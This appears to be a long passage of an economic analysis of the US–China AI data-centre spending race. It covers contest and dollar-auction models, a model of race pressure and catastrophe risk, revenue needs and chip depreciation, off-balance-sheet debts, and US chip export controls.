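DARPA did not get thinking machines either, but its money paid for advances in parallel computing and speech recognition, and for early self-driving vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University whose methods later projects built on. The Japanese challenge also helped lead Congress to reduce the antitrust penalties for companies that did research together. Congress made the change in 1984, after several American computer makers had formed a joint laboratory to compete with Japan.

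Both scares led to useful technology, but that does not show the money was well spent, since the government might have got better chips or speech recognition for less by paying for them directly. The scares also do not show that Americans are exaggerating China's abilities now. Most of the Soviet missiles Americans feared did not exist, whereas anyone can download and test the best Chinese models.

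The money also comes from different sources. Taxpayers paid for the missiles and for Strategic Computing, so officials could turn their fears directly into spending, whereas private companies pay for most of today's data centres. Even with its cost tripled to allow for inflation, the whole Strategic Computing programme cost about as much as Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta now spend in a day and a half.

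### How to tell the explanations apart

Internal company documents would be the best evidence. When managers ask a board to approve a data centre, they have to say what it is for and what would happen without it. If they cite customer contracts, that supports the demand explanation. If they compare the company's computing power with OpenAI's or China's, that shows which rival matters. Lawsuits and congressional investigations sometimes make such documents public.

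In the meantime, researchers could make more use of public records by counting how often the same companies mention China, per thousand words, in earnings calls, annual reports, testimony and policy submissions before and after R1. They could also compare how spending plans change after Chinese model releases with how they change after American releases and large customer contracts. Server orders would be more revealing than total capital spending because companies can change those orders within months.

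A setback for one side would be even more informative. If China lost access to advanced chips and American companies kept spending at the same rate, fear of China could not be the main reason. If customers cancelled orders and the companies kept building anyway, expected demand would seem a much weaker explanation. Researchers could measure the effect of removing obstacles by comparing how quickly companies build on similar sites with and without faster federal permits.

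## Why rivals double down: how contests produce overspending

American companies have good commercial reasons to build data centres, but a rival who wants the same prize can push a company or a country to spend more than it would have chosen to spend alone. Long before the AI boom, economists built models in which two careful rivals can each make a sensible decision and both end up poorer.

### Tullock's contest

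In 1980 the economist Gordon Tullock modelled how people compete for political favours, and his model became a standard one. Two rivals want a prize worth *V*. The first spends *x*, the second spends *y*, and neither gets its money back. Each rival's chance of winning equals its share of total spending, so the first wins with probability *x*/(*x* + *y*) and its expected net gain is *Vx*/(*x* + *y*) − *x*.

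The first rival should keep spending until one more dollar adds exactly a dollar to its expected winnings. An extra dollar raises its chance of winning by *y*/(*x* + *y*)², so it should stop where *Vy*/(*x* + *y*)² = 1. The second rival's condition is the same with *x* and *y* swapped, and both conditions can hold only if the two spend the same amount. Setting *y* = *x* gives *V*/(4*x*) = 1, so each spends *V*/4. Corchón shows in *The theory of contests* that this is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pair of spending levels at which neither rival would gain by changing its own spending alone.

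The contest between America and China adds a second motive, because many Americans fear what would happen if China won. Let *L* be the loss that each side suffers if the other wins. Winning brings *V* and avoids *L*, so the stake is *V* + *L*, and by the same derivation each side spends (*V* + *L*)/4.

The table works this out for an invented prize of $4 trillion. All amounts are in trillions of dollars.

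| Loss if the rival wins | Each spends | Winner's result | Loser's result | Expected result of racing | Result of quitting alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | +3 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | +2 | −6 | −2 | −4 |
| 16 | 5 | −1 | −21 | −11 | −16 |

Suppose the prize is worth 4. If the loser forfeits only what it spent, each rival spends 1 and the race is still worth entering. If losing also brings a loss of 4, each spends 2 and expects to end up 2 worse off. Had neither raced, both would have ended at zero, with no prize and no loss. If the loss is 16, each spends 5, so even the winner loses money. Each is willing to spend that much because winning leaves it 20 better off than losing.

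When both countries spend 2, as in the middle row, neither can improve its expected result of −2 by changing its spending alone. A country that quits saves its 2 but makes its rival's victory certain, so it loses 4. If it halves its spending to 1, its chance of winning falls to a third and its expected result falls to about −2.3. Spending 3 would raise its chance to 60% but lower its expected result to −2.2. If both halved their spending, their chances would stay the same and each would save 1.

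### Fear on one side or both

In this model, each extra dollar of feared loss makes each rival spend 25 cents more, whether or not the fear is justified. *Rent dissipation in simple Tullock contests* (Dickson et al., 2022) notes that contestants who overvalue a prize overspend on it. If the true loss is 4 but both governments believe it is 16, each spends 5 instead of 2, and each one's expected result falls from −2 to −5.

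The fear might also be one-sided. Suppose both countries see a prize of 4, but only the United States also fears a loss of 16. The American stake is then 20 and the Chinese stake is 4. Under Corchón's formula for unequal rivals, America spends about 2.8 and China about 0.6, and America wins five times out of six. If American warnings then convince Beijing that it also has 16 to lose, both countries spend 5, so America spends almost twice as much as before and its chance of winning falls to a half.

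As in this example, the United States spends at least five times as much as China on AI infrastructure. In the model, each side's spending is proportional to its stake, even when one side gets less for its money, so a five-to-one ratio would mean the United States had five times as much at stake. But the model assumes both sides can spend as much as they like. Chip shortages have held Chinese spending down, so the real ratio does not show that China cares less about winning.

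### The dollar auction

In Tullock's model, rivals decide once how much to spend, but real rivals can watch each other and add more, so they can end up spending much more than they intended. Shubik (1971) showed how this happens in *The Dollar Auction game*, using a party game in which an auctioneer sells a dollar bill to the highest bidder, but the second-highest bidder also has to pay their own bid.

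Conversable Economist's *Martin Shubik's Dollar Auction Game* (2011) describes a dollar auction in which one player has bid 20 cents and the other 25. The first player loses 20 cents by quitting, but could gain 70 cents by bidding 30 and winning. Once both bids pass 50 cents, the auctioneer makes a profit. When the bids reach 95 cents and a dollar, the lower bidder can quit and lose 95 cents, or bid $1.05 and lose only 5 cents if the other player stops. The other player then faces the same choice. Shubik reported that total payments of three to five dollars were "not uncommon".

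This differs from the sunk-cost error of treating money already spent as a reason to continue. The player who has bid 95 cents will not get them back either way. Raising the bid to $1.05 costs another 10 cents and wins a dollar if the rival stops, so it makes sense if the chance of the rival stopping is better than one in ten. Someone given the 95-cent position for free should make the same choice. A player makes the sunk-cost error by bidding again to avoid "wasting" the 95 cents, even though the rival is almost certain to reply.

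Ødegaard and Zheng (2017), in *Multilateral Deescalation in the Dollar Auction*, work out how fully rational players might behave. In one equilibrium with five-cent steps, two players get caught in a fight where whoever is behind has a 90% chance of bidding again. The 10% chance of quitting is just enough to make each new bid break even for the other player. Such a fight lasts nine more bids on average. Shubik recommended playing the game at a party "when spirits are high", and his guests were probably also making mistakes, since total payments would reach three dollars in only about one fight in 20.

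Ødegaard and Zheng also prove that in every equilibrium, the total amount the players expect to pay, as calculated before the auction starts, is at most a dollar. In some equilibria the first bidder gets the dollar for five cents because nobody else wants to start a bidding war. They suggest that escalation may not need a psychological explanation, since it could result from players failing to coordinate on one of these better outcomes.

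In *The Gonzo Size of the HyperScaler DataCenter Investment Boom*, the economist Brad DeLong applies the idea to AI, asking whether the hyperscalers are "lighting trillions of dollars on fire in a dollar auction". Their public arguments resemble the bidders'. According to Axios' *AI's $1 trillion risk keeps growing* (2026), big technology companies argue that they have to keep spending to stay ahead, even as their cash flow shrinks.

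But a company that loses the race still owns its data centres and can rent them out, whereas a losing bidder gets nothing. Money spent on training a model is more like a lost bid, because customers can switch when a rival releases a better one. A half-built data centre raises the same problem as the 95-cent bid. Finishing it may be the right decision even if starting it was a mistake, because the company compares the remaining cost with the whole value of the finished building.

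### Close races

How hard a racer tries may also depend on how close its rival is. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) models firms that respond to each other's progress while luck affects how fast they advance. In the main model, the leader tries harder than the follower, and effort increases as the gap narrows. When the two are close, the next step may decide who wins, so both have more reason to try. When they are far apart, the follower is unlikely to catch up, so both have less reason to try. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) finds the same pattern in a two-stage patent race.

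A follower's effort also depends on whether it can overtake the leader. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983) shows that the follower should drop out if the leader can be sure of keeping its lead, however small. If the follower has a chance to jump ahead, it competes hard. Chinese AI developers can learn from published research and from the outputs of American models, and they might find a better method of their own, so they have reasons to stay in the race.

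Laboratory experiments give these theories mixed support. In Zizzo's *Racing with uncertainty: a patent race experiment*, leaders invested more than followers only when the followers were far behind, and the size of the gap mostly did not have the predicted effect. However, Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, found that people made the most effort on average when they were tied.

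The gap between the United States and China fits the theory only partly. The United States leads and spends more, and spending has risen quickly in both countries while their best models have been only months apart. But American spending did not grow faster after DeepSeek's R1 suddenly made the gap look smaller, as it should have if closeness were driving it.

China's behaviour is also hard to explain with the theory. A follower so far behind in computing power would probably spend less if it expected computing power to decide the race, yet Chinese spending is rising fast. Chinese companies may be counting on efficient methods or may have more customers to serve. The theory may apply better to companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, whose closest competitors are American.

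### How much of the pressure comes from the contest

AI developers compete for a prize and share a danger, which gives them a reason to go too fast besides the temptation to cut safety work. In November 2026, the economist Li Gan separated these pressures in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The paper models three American companies, each of which chooses how much of its computing power to use for making its AI more capable. The model covers the period from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

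At full speed, half of computing power goes to this research, the period lasts 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Gan takes these figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and uses them as illustrations rather than measurements.

Going more slowly leaves time for safety research. Each company compares the danger that one more month of delay would remove with what the month would cost it. The "hurdle" is the smallest reduction in danger for which it would accept the delay. For a racing company the hurdle is 8.3% a month, measured as a reduction in the total hazard, which is the monthly rates of catastrophe added up over the whole period. It has three parts:

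| Source of pressure | Why it makes a company hurry | Contribution to the hurdle, per month |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting | Money that arrives later is worth less today | 0.25% |
| Shared danger | With three companies, each counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds | 0.50% |
| Contest | Arriving earlier improves its chance of taking the prize from the others | 7.5% |

The formula for the racing hurdle is *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*, where *N* is the number of companies, *r* is the monthly discount rate and *π* is the prize's share of everything the companies have at stake, which Gan sets at one half. The remaining symbol, *κ*, measures how much a head start matters. Gan's value of 0.075 means that a one-year head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5. A common rule that set the same pace for all three companies would leave only *Nr*, so the racing hurdle is 33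 times as high as the hurdle under that rule.

The contest therefore accounts for 94% of the difference between the racing hurdle and the hurdle under a common rule. Its share of the extra risk is less clear, because it depends on which of the two pressures is removed first. In the main scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 75% under racing and 6% under a common rule. Removing only the contest lowers the risk to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap. But if each company first has to count all the danger that its own research adds, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards closes only 39% of the original gap. The order matters because the two pressures multiply each other. A company that ignores two thirds of the danger gives three times as much weight to every advantage of speed, including a better chance at the prize.

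| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | Share of the extra risk due to the contest, if removed first | If removed second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 91% | 39% | 65% |
| 25% | 69% | 20% | 44% |

These shares depend heavily on how Gan sets up the model. Gan chooses *κ* so that racing companies put half their computing power into research, and acknowledges that this choice largely determines the 94% figure. The contest's share is everything that discounting and shared danger cannot explain, which could include fear of China or optimism about safety.

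Optimism about the risk might be enough to make companies go at least as fast as in the main scenario, even without a contest. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is only 10%, an extra month of delay removes just 0.63% of the hazard, less than the 0.75% needed to justify the delay given discounting and shared danger alone. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the risk are 5 to 10%, though those surveys did not ask about a full-speed race. Fudenberg and Koh likewise find that when the danger is low relative to the profits from further development, a company keeps developing whatever its rival does. They suggest that their model may also apply to the United States and China.

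Gan's model is about the pace of research among American companies. It does not estimate how much they overspend on data centres, because in the model computing power grows at the same rate whatever they do. It also leaves out Chinese competitors.

### Where the models fit AI badly

Unlike spending in Tullock's contest, spending on data centres produces something of value to customers, but this changes the result less than it might seem. If each dollar spent brings back 50 cents on average, whoever wins, both rivals act as if a dollar cost them 50 cents. With a prize of 4 and no penalty for losing, each spends 2 instead of 1 and gets 1 back, so its net cost is the same as it would be without the revenue.

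If another dollar of spending reliably earns more than a dollar, a company would want to spend it even without a rival, so whether the contest causes overspending depends partly on the actual returns. The contest models also leave out the benefits to customers, who may gain more from cheap AI than investors lose.

Adding rivals increases the waste in Tullock's contest. Two rivals together spend half the value of the prize, and five spend 80% of it, although each of the five spends less than each of the two. But adding American companies to a contest with China is different from adding rivals, because if an American victory would benefit all the companies, each has a reason to let the others pay for it.

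Corchón shows that this effect can be so strong that a group makes no more effort than one member would alone. This happens when every unit of effort costs the same and members contribute voluntarily. Suppose four American companies would each gain $1 trillion from a national victory and cared about nothing else. Together they would spend as if the stake were $1 trillion, not $4 trillion. They would also have little reason to pay to prevent national losses that fell mainly on other people. Private companies could therefore spend too little on beating China even if they spend too much competing with each other. The worked example with a large *L* is a better description of two governments spending their own budgets than of Amazon and Alibaba.

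The prize may also have more than one winner. *Search Contests* (2026), which models rivals who keep paying to search for a better result, notes that several AI laboratories can profit and that their earnings depend on how good their models are. But sharing the market reduces spending only if a company can keep a good part of it without matching its rivals' budgets. If each company's share of the market matches its share of total spending, its incentives are the same as in a contest with one winner. The economist Leppälä finds that having several winners wastes a smaller fraction of the prizes but increases total spending.

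Money may also buy less of an advantage than Tullock's formula assumes. In the formula, a country that spends five times as much as its rival is five times as likely to win. Yet China's best open-weight model is only about three months behind the best public American one. If the odds of winning grew with the square root of spending instead, each rival in the worked example would spend half as much. The small gap between the models is less reassuring, though, if AI improves so quickly that a three-month lead decides the outcome.

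Other models give different results for how much of the prize rivals waste. In *Search Contests*, rivals who can search for as long as they like together spend the prize's whole value. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) finds that two equal rivals who fight a series of battles never waste all of it. Hsiao (2026), in *The AI investment race is building its own bust, BIS paper warns*, reports on a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. The paper estimates that the AI race leads technology companies to build about 50% more computing capacity than would be efficient. The race also makes an industry-wide bust more likely, because the companies finance part of this capacity with debt and by investing in one another.

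## Whether the current spending is excessive

People who call AI spending excessive may be making different claims. Some think investors will not earn their money back. Others think society would gain more by using the money, electricity and engineers for something else. Either of these claims can be true without the other, because companies' profits from data centres can differ from the benefit to the country. Still others think the spending adds no security because China matches it.

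### What customers pay for AI

OpenAI and Anthropic together now sell roughly $100 billion of AI a year. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) at $50 billion in October. *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that this figure had not grown two months later, and that OpenAI's revenue for the quarter was running almost 20% below the company's projections.

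Anthropic is growing much faster. It took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, 14 times as much as a year earlier, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), an article on the prospectus the company filed before selling shares to the public. It took in $11.6 billion of that in the second quarter, a pace of about $46 billion a year.

Cloud revenue is larger, but much of it comes from ordinary storage and hosting. The investment bank Jefferies calculated that American cloud companies' capex was 130% of their cloud revenue in the second quarter, according to an AI-written summary of its report, 金融界's *中国云厂商资本开支转向智能算力* (2026). Amazon, Google and Microsoft plan about $590 billion of capex this year. At the same ratio, their cloud revenue would be about $450 billion, though this is a rough estimate because Amazon's capex also includes warehouses. Adding the developers'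 $100 billion to that figure would count some revenue twice, since they spend much of it on cloud computing.

All four of the biggest spenders said in July that customers want more than they can supply. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), finds that AI use is growing quickly and that demand from data centres has pushed up the price of memory chips. But most firms still use AI lightly or not at all. Half of the Fortune 500, America's largest companies by revenue, pay Anthropic $100,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of their expenses, according to Fried (2026) in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*. They could easily afford to spend more, but they could also stop without much trouble, because many of Anthropic's customers pay by usage and have made no long commitment.

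### Promises and debts

Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have promised to spend far more than they have spent so far. Their future commitments total over $3 trillion, according to a Bloomberg count relayed by ITHome's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026). Leases make up $1.3 trillion and other purchases $1.9 trillion. Alphabet's commitments, at over $1 trillion, are almost eight times as large as a year earlier. Meta's exceed $800 billion, and nearly half of that is for data centre leases that have not yet started, some with payments spread over 30 years.

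A purchase commitment is a signed promise to pay for something the seller has not delivered, and it stays off the balance sheet until delivery (Sean, 2026, *Purchase Commitments, Explained*). Companies count these commitments differently. Meta's total includes consumer gadgets, Alphabet's and Amazon's include content licences, and Microsoft's purchase figures date from June. The $3 trillion is therefore not all for AI. It is also not due soon, but it does limit how quickly the companies could cut spending if demand fell.

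The cloud companies' order books depend partly on commitments from AI developers. Anthropic has signed computing contracts worth $630 billion, and Tully reports that it cannot cancel 70% of them, or $441 billion. That is more than nine years of revenue at its second-quarter pace. In November, Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in its initial public offering, ahead of the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Together with the $122 billion Anthropic already held, that would cover a little under half of the $441 billion.

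Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first six months of the year came through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also own shares in the company and supply its computing power. These sales are real, because outside customers pay for them. But if those customers spent less, the three companies would lose marketplace fees and computing orders, and their shares in Anthropic would fall in value.

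Other debts belong to companies set up for a single project. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) finds that hyperscalers increasingly rent data centres owned by outside investors as their capital spending outgrows their cash flow. An earlier draft of the paper describes Hyperion, Meta's data centre in Louisiana. The company that owns it borrowed $27 billion against $30 billion of assets. Meta will rent the site from 2029 under successive four-year leases and can leave at the end of each. If it leaves, the owner will sell the site, and Meta will make up any shortfall below a guaranteed price. Meta has therefore taken on much of the risk, although the guarantee does not yet appear on its balance sheet. The draft cites an estimate by the rating agency Moody's that hyperscalers had $970 billion of lease commitments, of which $660 billion were off their balance sheets.

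### How much revenue the data centres must earn

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend about $730 billion in 2026. If they write all of it off over five years, the cost is $146 billion a year. If half of what customers pay for AI is left to cover that cost (a 50% gross margin), customers would have to spend $292 billion a year, about three times what OpenAI and Anthropic now take in.

Anthropic's accounts suggest that about half of revenue does reach the owners of the data centres. It paid $5.6 billion for computing power in the second quarter, or 48% of its revenue. But the owners also have to pay for electricity and staff. If they want to recover their investment and earn 10% a year on it, the yearly cost rises to $193 billion and the revenue needed to $385 billion.

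The assumed five-year life is more doubtful than the margin, because the companies' assets last for very different lengths of time. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that IT equipment accounts for about two thirds of the cost of an AI data centre, and the building and its power supply for the other third. The table applies that split to the $730 billion, assumes that buildings last 20 years and excludes profit.

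| Life of the IT equipment | Yearly write-off | Revenue needed at a 50% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 6 years | $93 billion | $187 billion |
| 5 years | $110 billion | $219 billion |
| 3 years | $174 billion | $349 billion |
| 2 years | $256 billion | $511 billion |

Companies usually write chips off over five or six years. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* argues that they stay useful for only one to three years, because they wear out and better ones replace them. SiliconANGLE (2025) expects chips to stay in use for six years, moving to easier work as they age: two years training frontier models, two answering users' questions, and two on jobs that can wait.

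Market evidence on how long AI chips stay valuable is mixed. Rents for Nvidia's older chips had slumped by late 2025, and Amazon had shortened the accounting life of some servers from six years to five, according to Advisor Perspectives (2025). Yet by July 2026 other companies were offering to rent Meta's computing power for much more than Meta had paid. A chip's useful life probably depends on how scarce computing power is. During a shortage almost any working chip can earn money, but in a glut an old one may not earn enough to cover its electricity. Amazon's payback period of just under three years leaves a comfortable profit if its servers last for six years and almost none if they last for three.

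These sums cover only one year's purchases. If the companies spend $730 billion every year and write it off over five years, annual write-offs eventually reach $730 billion, and customers have to pay $1.46 trillion a year. AI revenue is growing fast enough to make that conceivable, but OpenAI's flat autumn shows that growth can stall. Investors could still do badly on what the companies build next, even if they do well on what has been built so far.

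### Returns in China

Chinese developers earn even less in relation to what the country spends. Their AI models bring in about $10.7 billion a year, less than 8% of this year's $139 billion in capital spending on AI infrastructure, according to Rhodium Group figures reported by Stan. In the United States, sales by OpenAI and Anthropic equal about 12% of Rhodium's $800 billion estimate for data centre spending. Under the same five-year, 50% assumptions, China's spending would require about $56 billion of revenue a year, five times what its models now earn. Many Chinese developers also charge little, so their margins may well be below 50%.

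Both percentages leave out what cloud companies earn from other customers. Jefferies' ratios include that revenue and make the two countries look more alike.

| Capital expenditure as a share of | Chinese cloud companies | American cloud companies |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud revenue, second quarter of 2026 | 176% | 130% |
| Cloud revenue, average of the last four quarters | 111% | 119% |
| All revenue, second quarter of 2026 | 25% | 33% |

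A company can have a ratio above 100% without losing money, because servers bought in one quarter earn revenue for years. A ratio that keeps rising, though, suggests that revenue is not catching up. Jefferies considers the American companies more exposed because they rely on selling access to closed models through the cloud, while Tencent and Alibaba can also recover their costs through better advertising and shopping recommendations. But Google and Meta can also recover costs in these ways.

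Chinese technology companies also have less spare cash to cover their AI spending than before. In December 2025 an analyst at the Swiss bank UBS thought a Chinese AI bubble unlikely, partly because large cloud companies' capital spending took only half of their operating cash flow, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Tech Giants Keep AI Spending in Check, Making Bubble Unlikely*. By the second quarter of 2026 Tencent had reported negative free cash flow for the first time, at minus 13.8 billion yuan, according to NextFin News. Its free cash flow would have been clearly positive without about 51 billion yuan of advance payments for computing power. Alibaba's position is weaker. Its capital spending rose 75% in that quarter while its net profit fell 75%, according to Bamboo Works' *China’s AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment*. It then sold about $10.2 billion of new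 shares.

Chinese officials have also worried about duplicate projects. In July 2025 Xi Jinping asked whether every province needed to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. That month Reuters reported that many data centres backed by local governments were running at 20 to 30% of capacity. An article in Caixin Global nevertheless argues that China invests too little in AI, and that redundant state projects are acceptable if they help avoid technological stagnation.

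### What the spending does for the American economy

In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) finds that the build-out has so far had a small effect on American output. He used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to compare actual investment with a scenario in which data centre spending had stayed on its earlier trend. By the third quarter of 2026, the extra spending had reached 1.3% of GDP, but about one percentage point of that went on imported equipment, which adds nothing to American output, so GDP was only about 0.3% higher. Including the stock market boom, which makes shareholders feel richer and spend more, brings the effect to 0.6%.

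Some other estimates sound much larger. Caixin Global's article attributes almost half of American GDP growth in the first quarter of 2026 to AI investment, but that figure probably counts equipment without subtracting imports. It is also a share of one quarter's growth, whereas Furman measures a change in the size of the whole economy.

We can't tell from either number whether the investment is worthwhile, since paying people to dig holes would also raise demand. Society gains from a data centre if people can do more with it than with the same resources used elsewhere. Furman estimates that spending on data centres and their equipment is about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP, which puts GDP at around $34 trillion. The $146 billion yearly cost of the 2026 purchases is then about 0.4% of GDP. The machines cover their cost if, after running costs, they make Americans better off by more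 than that each year for five years.

There is little evidence so far that AI has raised productivity much. Furman calls the evidence of higher productivity debatable and the effect small. Carollo and colleagues also find small effects, and think the recent rise in productivity growth probably has causes that predate generative AI. But businesses often take years to reorganise around a new technology, and official statistics miss much of the benefit people get from cheap or free products. *What the AI boom is doing for Americans* (Smith, 2026) cites as a warning the economist Paul Krugman's 1998 prediction that the internet would matter no more to the economy than the fax machine. Later studies found large gains to consumers from online shopping and fast internet access.

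Meanwhile, private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Over the past year, construction spending on commercial and industrial buildings, excluding data centres and power, fell 13% after adjusting for costs, and factory construction fell 22%. AI probably caused part of this decline, since strong demand keeps interest rates up and data centres compete for builders and electrical equipment. But it cannot explain all of it, because offices, for example, were struggling well before the boom, and a surge of subsidised factory building had already peaked.

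Caixin Global's article gives a reason to think private companies would normally spend too little on AI. Most of the benefit goes to users, and a developer cannot charge for all of it. An overheated stock market may offset this by leading investors to fund what society needs. But a company also bears only part of the harm if its AI goes out of control, so the same reasoning can favour less spending.

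### Railways, fibre and short-lived chips

Supporters of the spending often point to earlier booms that ruined investors but left useful infrastructure behind. Britain's railway investors lost heavily after the mania of the 1840s, but trains still run on many of the lines they paid for. American telecom companies laid far more fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s than anyone could use. WorldCom and Global Crossing went bankrupt in 2002, and later owners used the cables to carry internet traffic cheaply. Van Nieuwerburgh expects the AI build-out to be larger, relative to the economy, than the American railway and telecom booms.

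The comparison with fibre suits buildings and power lines much better than chips. Engineers could send more data through old fibre by changing the equipment at each end, whereas chips become less competitive every year as newer ones do more work per unit of electricity. By Van Nieuwerburgh's split, about $240 billion of this year's $730 billion is going to buildings and power infrastructure that might serve a later owner for decades, though even these may need expensive changes to power and cool newer machines. The other $490 billion or so is going to equipment that a later owner could use for a few years at most.

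A crash would still let many people use those chips cheaply while they lasted, and the software and methods developed on them would remain useful afterwards. The chips' short lives also help investors, because a glut of chips disappears within a few years if companies stop buying, whereas a glut of fibre can hold down prices for a decade. So the railway argument is right that investors' losses can benefit other people, but with AI those benefits would have to come much faster.

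### Whether China cancels out the American spending

The spending can be justified on security grounds only if it improves America's position relative to China. On current plans that position will hardly change in 2027, because spending will grow at about the same rate in both countries. Rhodium Group expects Chinese capital spending on AI infrastructure to grow by 39%. Spending by four American companies would grow by about 37% if it reached the $1 trillion that Fitzgerald thinks likely.

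Whether American or Chinese cloud companies are increasing their capital spending faster depends on the period measured. Jefferies finds that in the four quarters to June 2026, capital spending rose 76% at the American companies and 30% at the Chinese ones. In the second quarter alone, it rose 88% at the American companies and 105% at the Chinese ones. China may therefore have begun to match America's growth only this year. It still spends far less, so even if spending grew at the same rate in both countries, the gap in the number of machines would widen.

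Despite that wider gap, America's lead in public models is still only about three months. The lead might have vanished without the extra spending, so its small size does not prove that the money was wasted. Chinese growth may not be a response to American growth, since Chinese companies also have customers to serve. The claim that China cancels out the benefit of American spending is plausible for money meant to build a better model first. It is weaker for money that lets America run more copies of a model, because China cannot easily match that.

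### How a crash could hurt the leader

A country that funds its lead by borrowing and selling shares can lose ground when investors change their minds. In Furman's simulation, if the data centre boom ended and the AI stock gains disappeared, American growth would fall by about half a percentage point in the first year and a quarter of a point in the second, well short of a recession. But the simulation uses the Federal Reserve's model, which treats a fall roughly as a rise in reverse, and Furman asks whether that is right. Seven companies account for about two fifths of the rise in American share values since ChatGPT appeared, and losses that large could spread through frightened lenders and bankrupt suppliers in ways that gains do not.

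Hyperion shows how the damage might spread. If developers needed less computing power, the hyperscalers could keep using their own buildings and stop renting others. The owners of the rented buildings have borrowed up to 90% of the buildings' value, so a modest fall in price would wipe out the owners' equity and leave lenders dependent on guarantees from the same hyperscalers. Anthropic and other young developers would still owe their minimum payments for computing power and would find it harder to sell shares to cover them.

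ORF Middle East argues in a commentary that such a crash could let China become the leading technological power. That claim seems too strong if the slump is short. The machines would still be in America, and most of the chips would be fairly new, since almost three quarters of the four companies' capital spending since 2023 came in 2025 and 2026. China's developers also depend on share prices. But China has less at stake, because its AI infrastructure spending is below 1% of its GDP. Its state banks could also keep lending to chipmakers after private investors left.

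A slump of several years would be more dangerous to America. Aging chips would not be replaced, researchers would move to other work, and Nvidia, with fewer customers at home, would have more reason to press for sales to China. The commentary recommends keeping the bubble going until the economy can absorb it, even by holding back breakthroughs that would make existing hardware obsolete. Holding them back would protect investors but give up some of the technological lead that the spending was meant to secure, and Chinese developers could continue to advance.

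### Figures to watch through 2028

If American capital spending reaches $1 trillion in 2027, companies will need about $690 billion of revenue a year to recover what they spend in 2026 and 2027, assuming the same five-year life and 50% margin. Most of those data centres should be open by the end of 2028, so the companies' accounts will then be a much better guide than today's forecasts to whether the spending was excessive.

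| Claim | Figures to follow | Evidence for the claim | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors will not earn their money back | Yearly AI revenue, and rents for three-year-old chips | Revenue stays far below $690 billion and rents barely cover electricity | Revenue approaches $690 billion and old chips stay fully rented |
| Society would gain more from other uses | Productivity in industries that use AI heavily, and investment outside AI | Productivity stays flat while other investment keeps shrinking | Heavy users pull ahead of similar firms that use little AI |
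| China cancels out the spending | The ratio of the two countries' computing power, and the delay between their best models | Both stay the same while both budgets grow | The delay lengthens after American computing power pulls ahead |

Revenue is the easiest indicator to misread. Analysts should exclude what AI developers pay cloud companies and count only what businesses and consumers outside the AI industry pay. They should also check whether customers renew their contracts at similar prices, because a shortage of capacity can make almost any data centre look profitable. Some losses could take longer to appear. For example, Meta cannot leave its Hyperion lease until 2033, and its rent will hide any fall in the site's value until then.

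## How rivalry with China has shaped American policy on chips, capital and companies

Rivalry with China has changed what American companies may sell, which startups American investors may fund and which safety rules companies face. Officials and lawmakers have cited the rivalry as a reason both to withhold chips from China and to sell them, and as a reason for both fewer rules and closer supervision.

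### From the 2022 controls to the H200

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened the limits a year later. The official reason, given in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), is that China could use the technology to modernise its armed forces and threaten the United States and its allies.

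Nvidia kept selling to China by designing weaker chips that met each new limit. The Trump administration blocked the last of these, the H20, in April 2025 and allowed it again in July, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied the president in person. Phenomenal World reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then angered Chinese officials by saying on television that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack". They told developers not to buy the H20, and a few weeks later China's internet regulator banned purchases of Nvidia chips.

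The next chip in dispute, the H200, has more than six times the H20's rated processing performance. President Trump said he would allow sales to approved Chinese customers after meeting Xi Jinping in late 2025, and again Huang had lobbied for months. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption that officials would refuse a licence with a review of each application. BIS called the change necessary to secure the benefits of American leadership in AI, and attached conditions meant to keep China's computing power below America's:

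- American customers must not have to wait longer for the same chip, and making it must not use factory capacity that they need.
- Shipments of a chip to China and Macau must not exceed half of its shipments to American users.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples before export.
- The buyer must screen its own customers, so that barred organisations cannot use the chips remotely.

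Washington approved sales of Nvidia AI chips to ten companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). In the quarter that ended on 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed products from the H200's generation. That is about 7% of what Rhodium Group expects Chinese firms to spend on AI infrastructure in an average quarter of 2026. Nvidia then stopped shipping the products without explanation.

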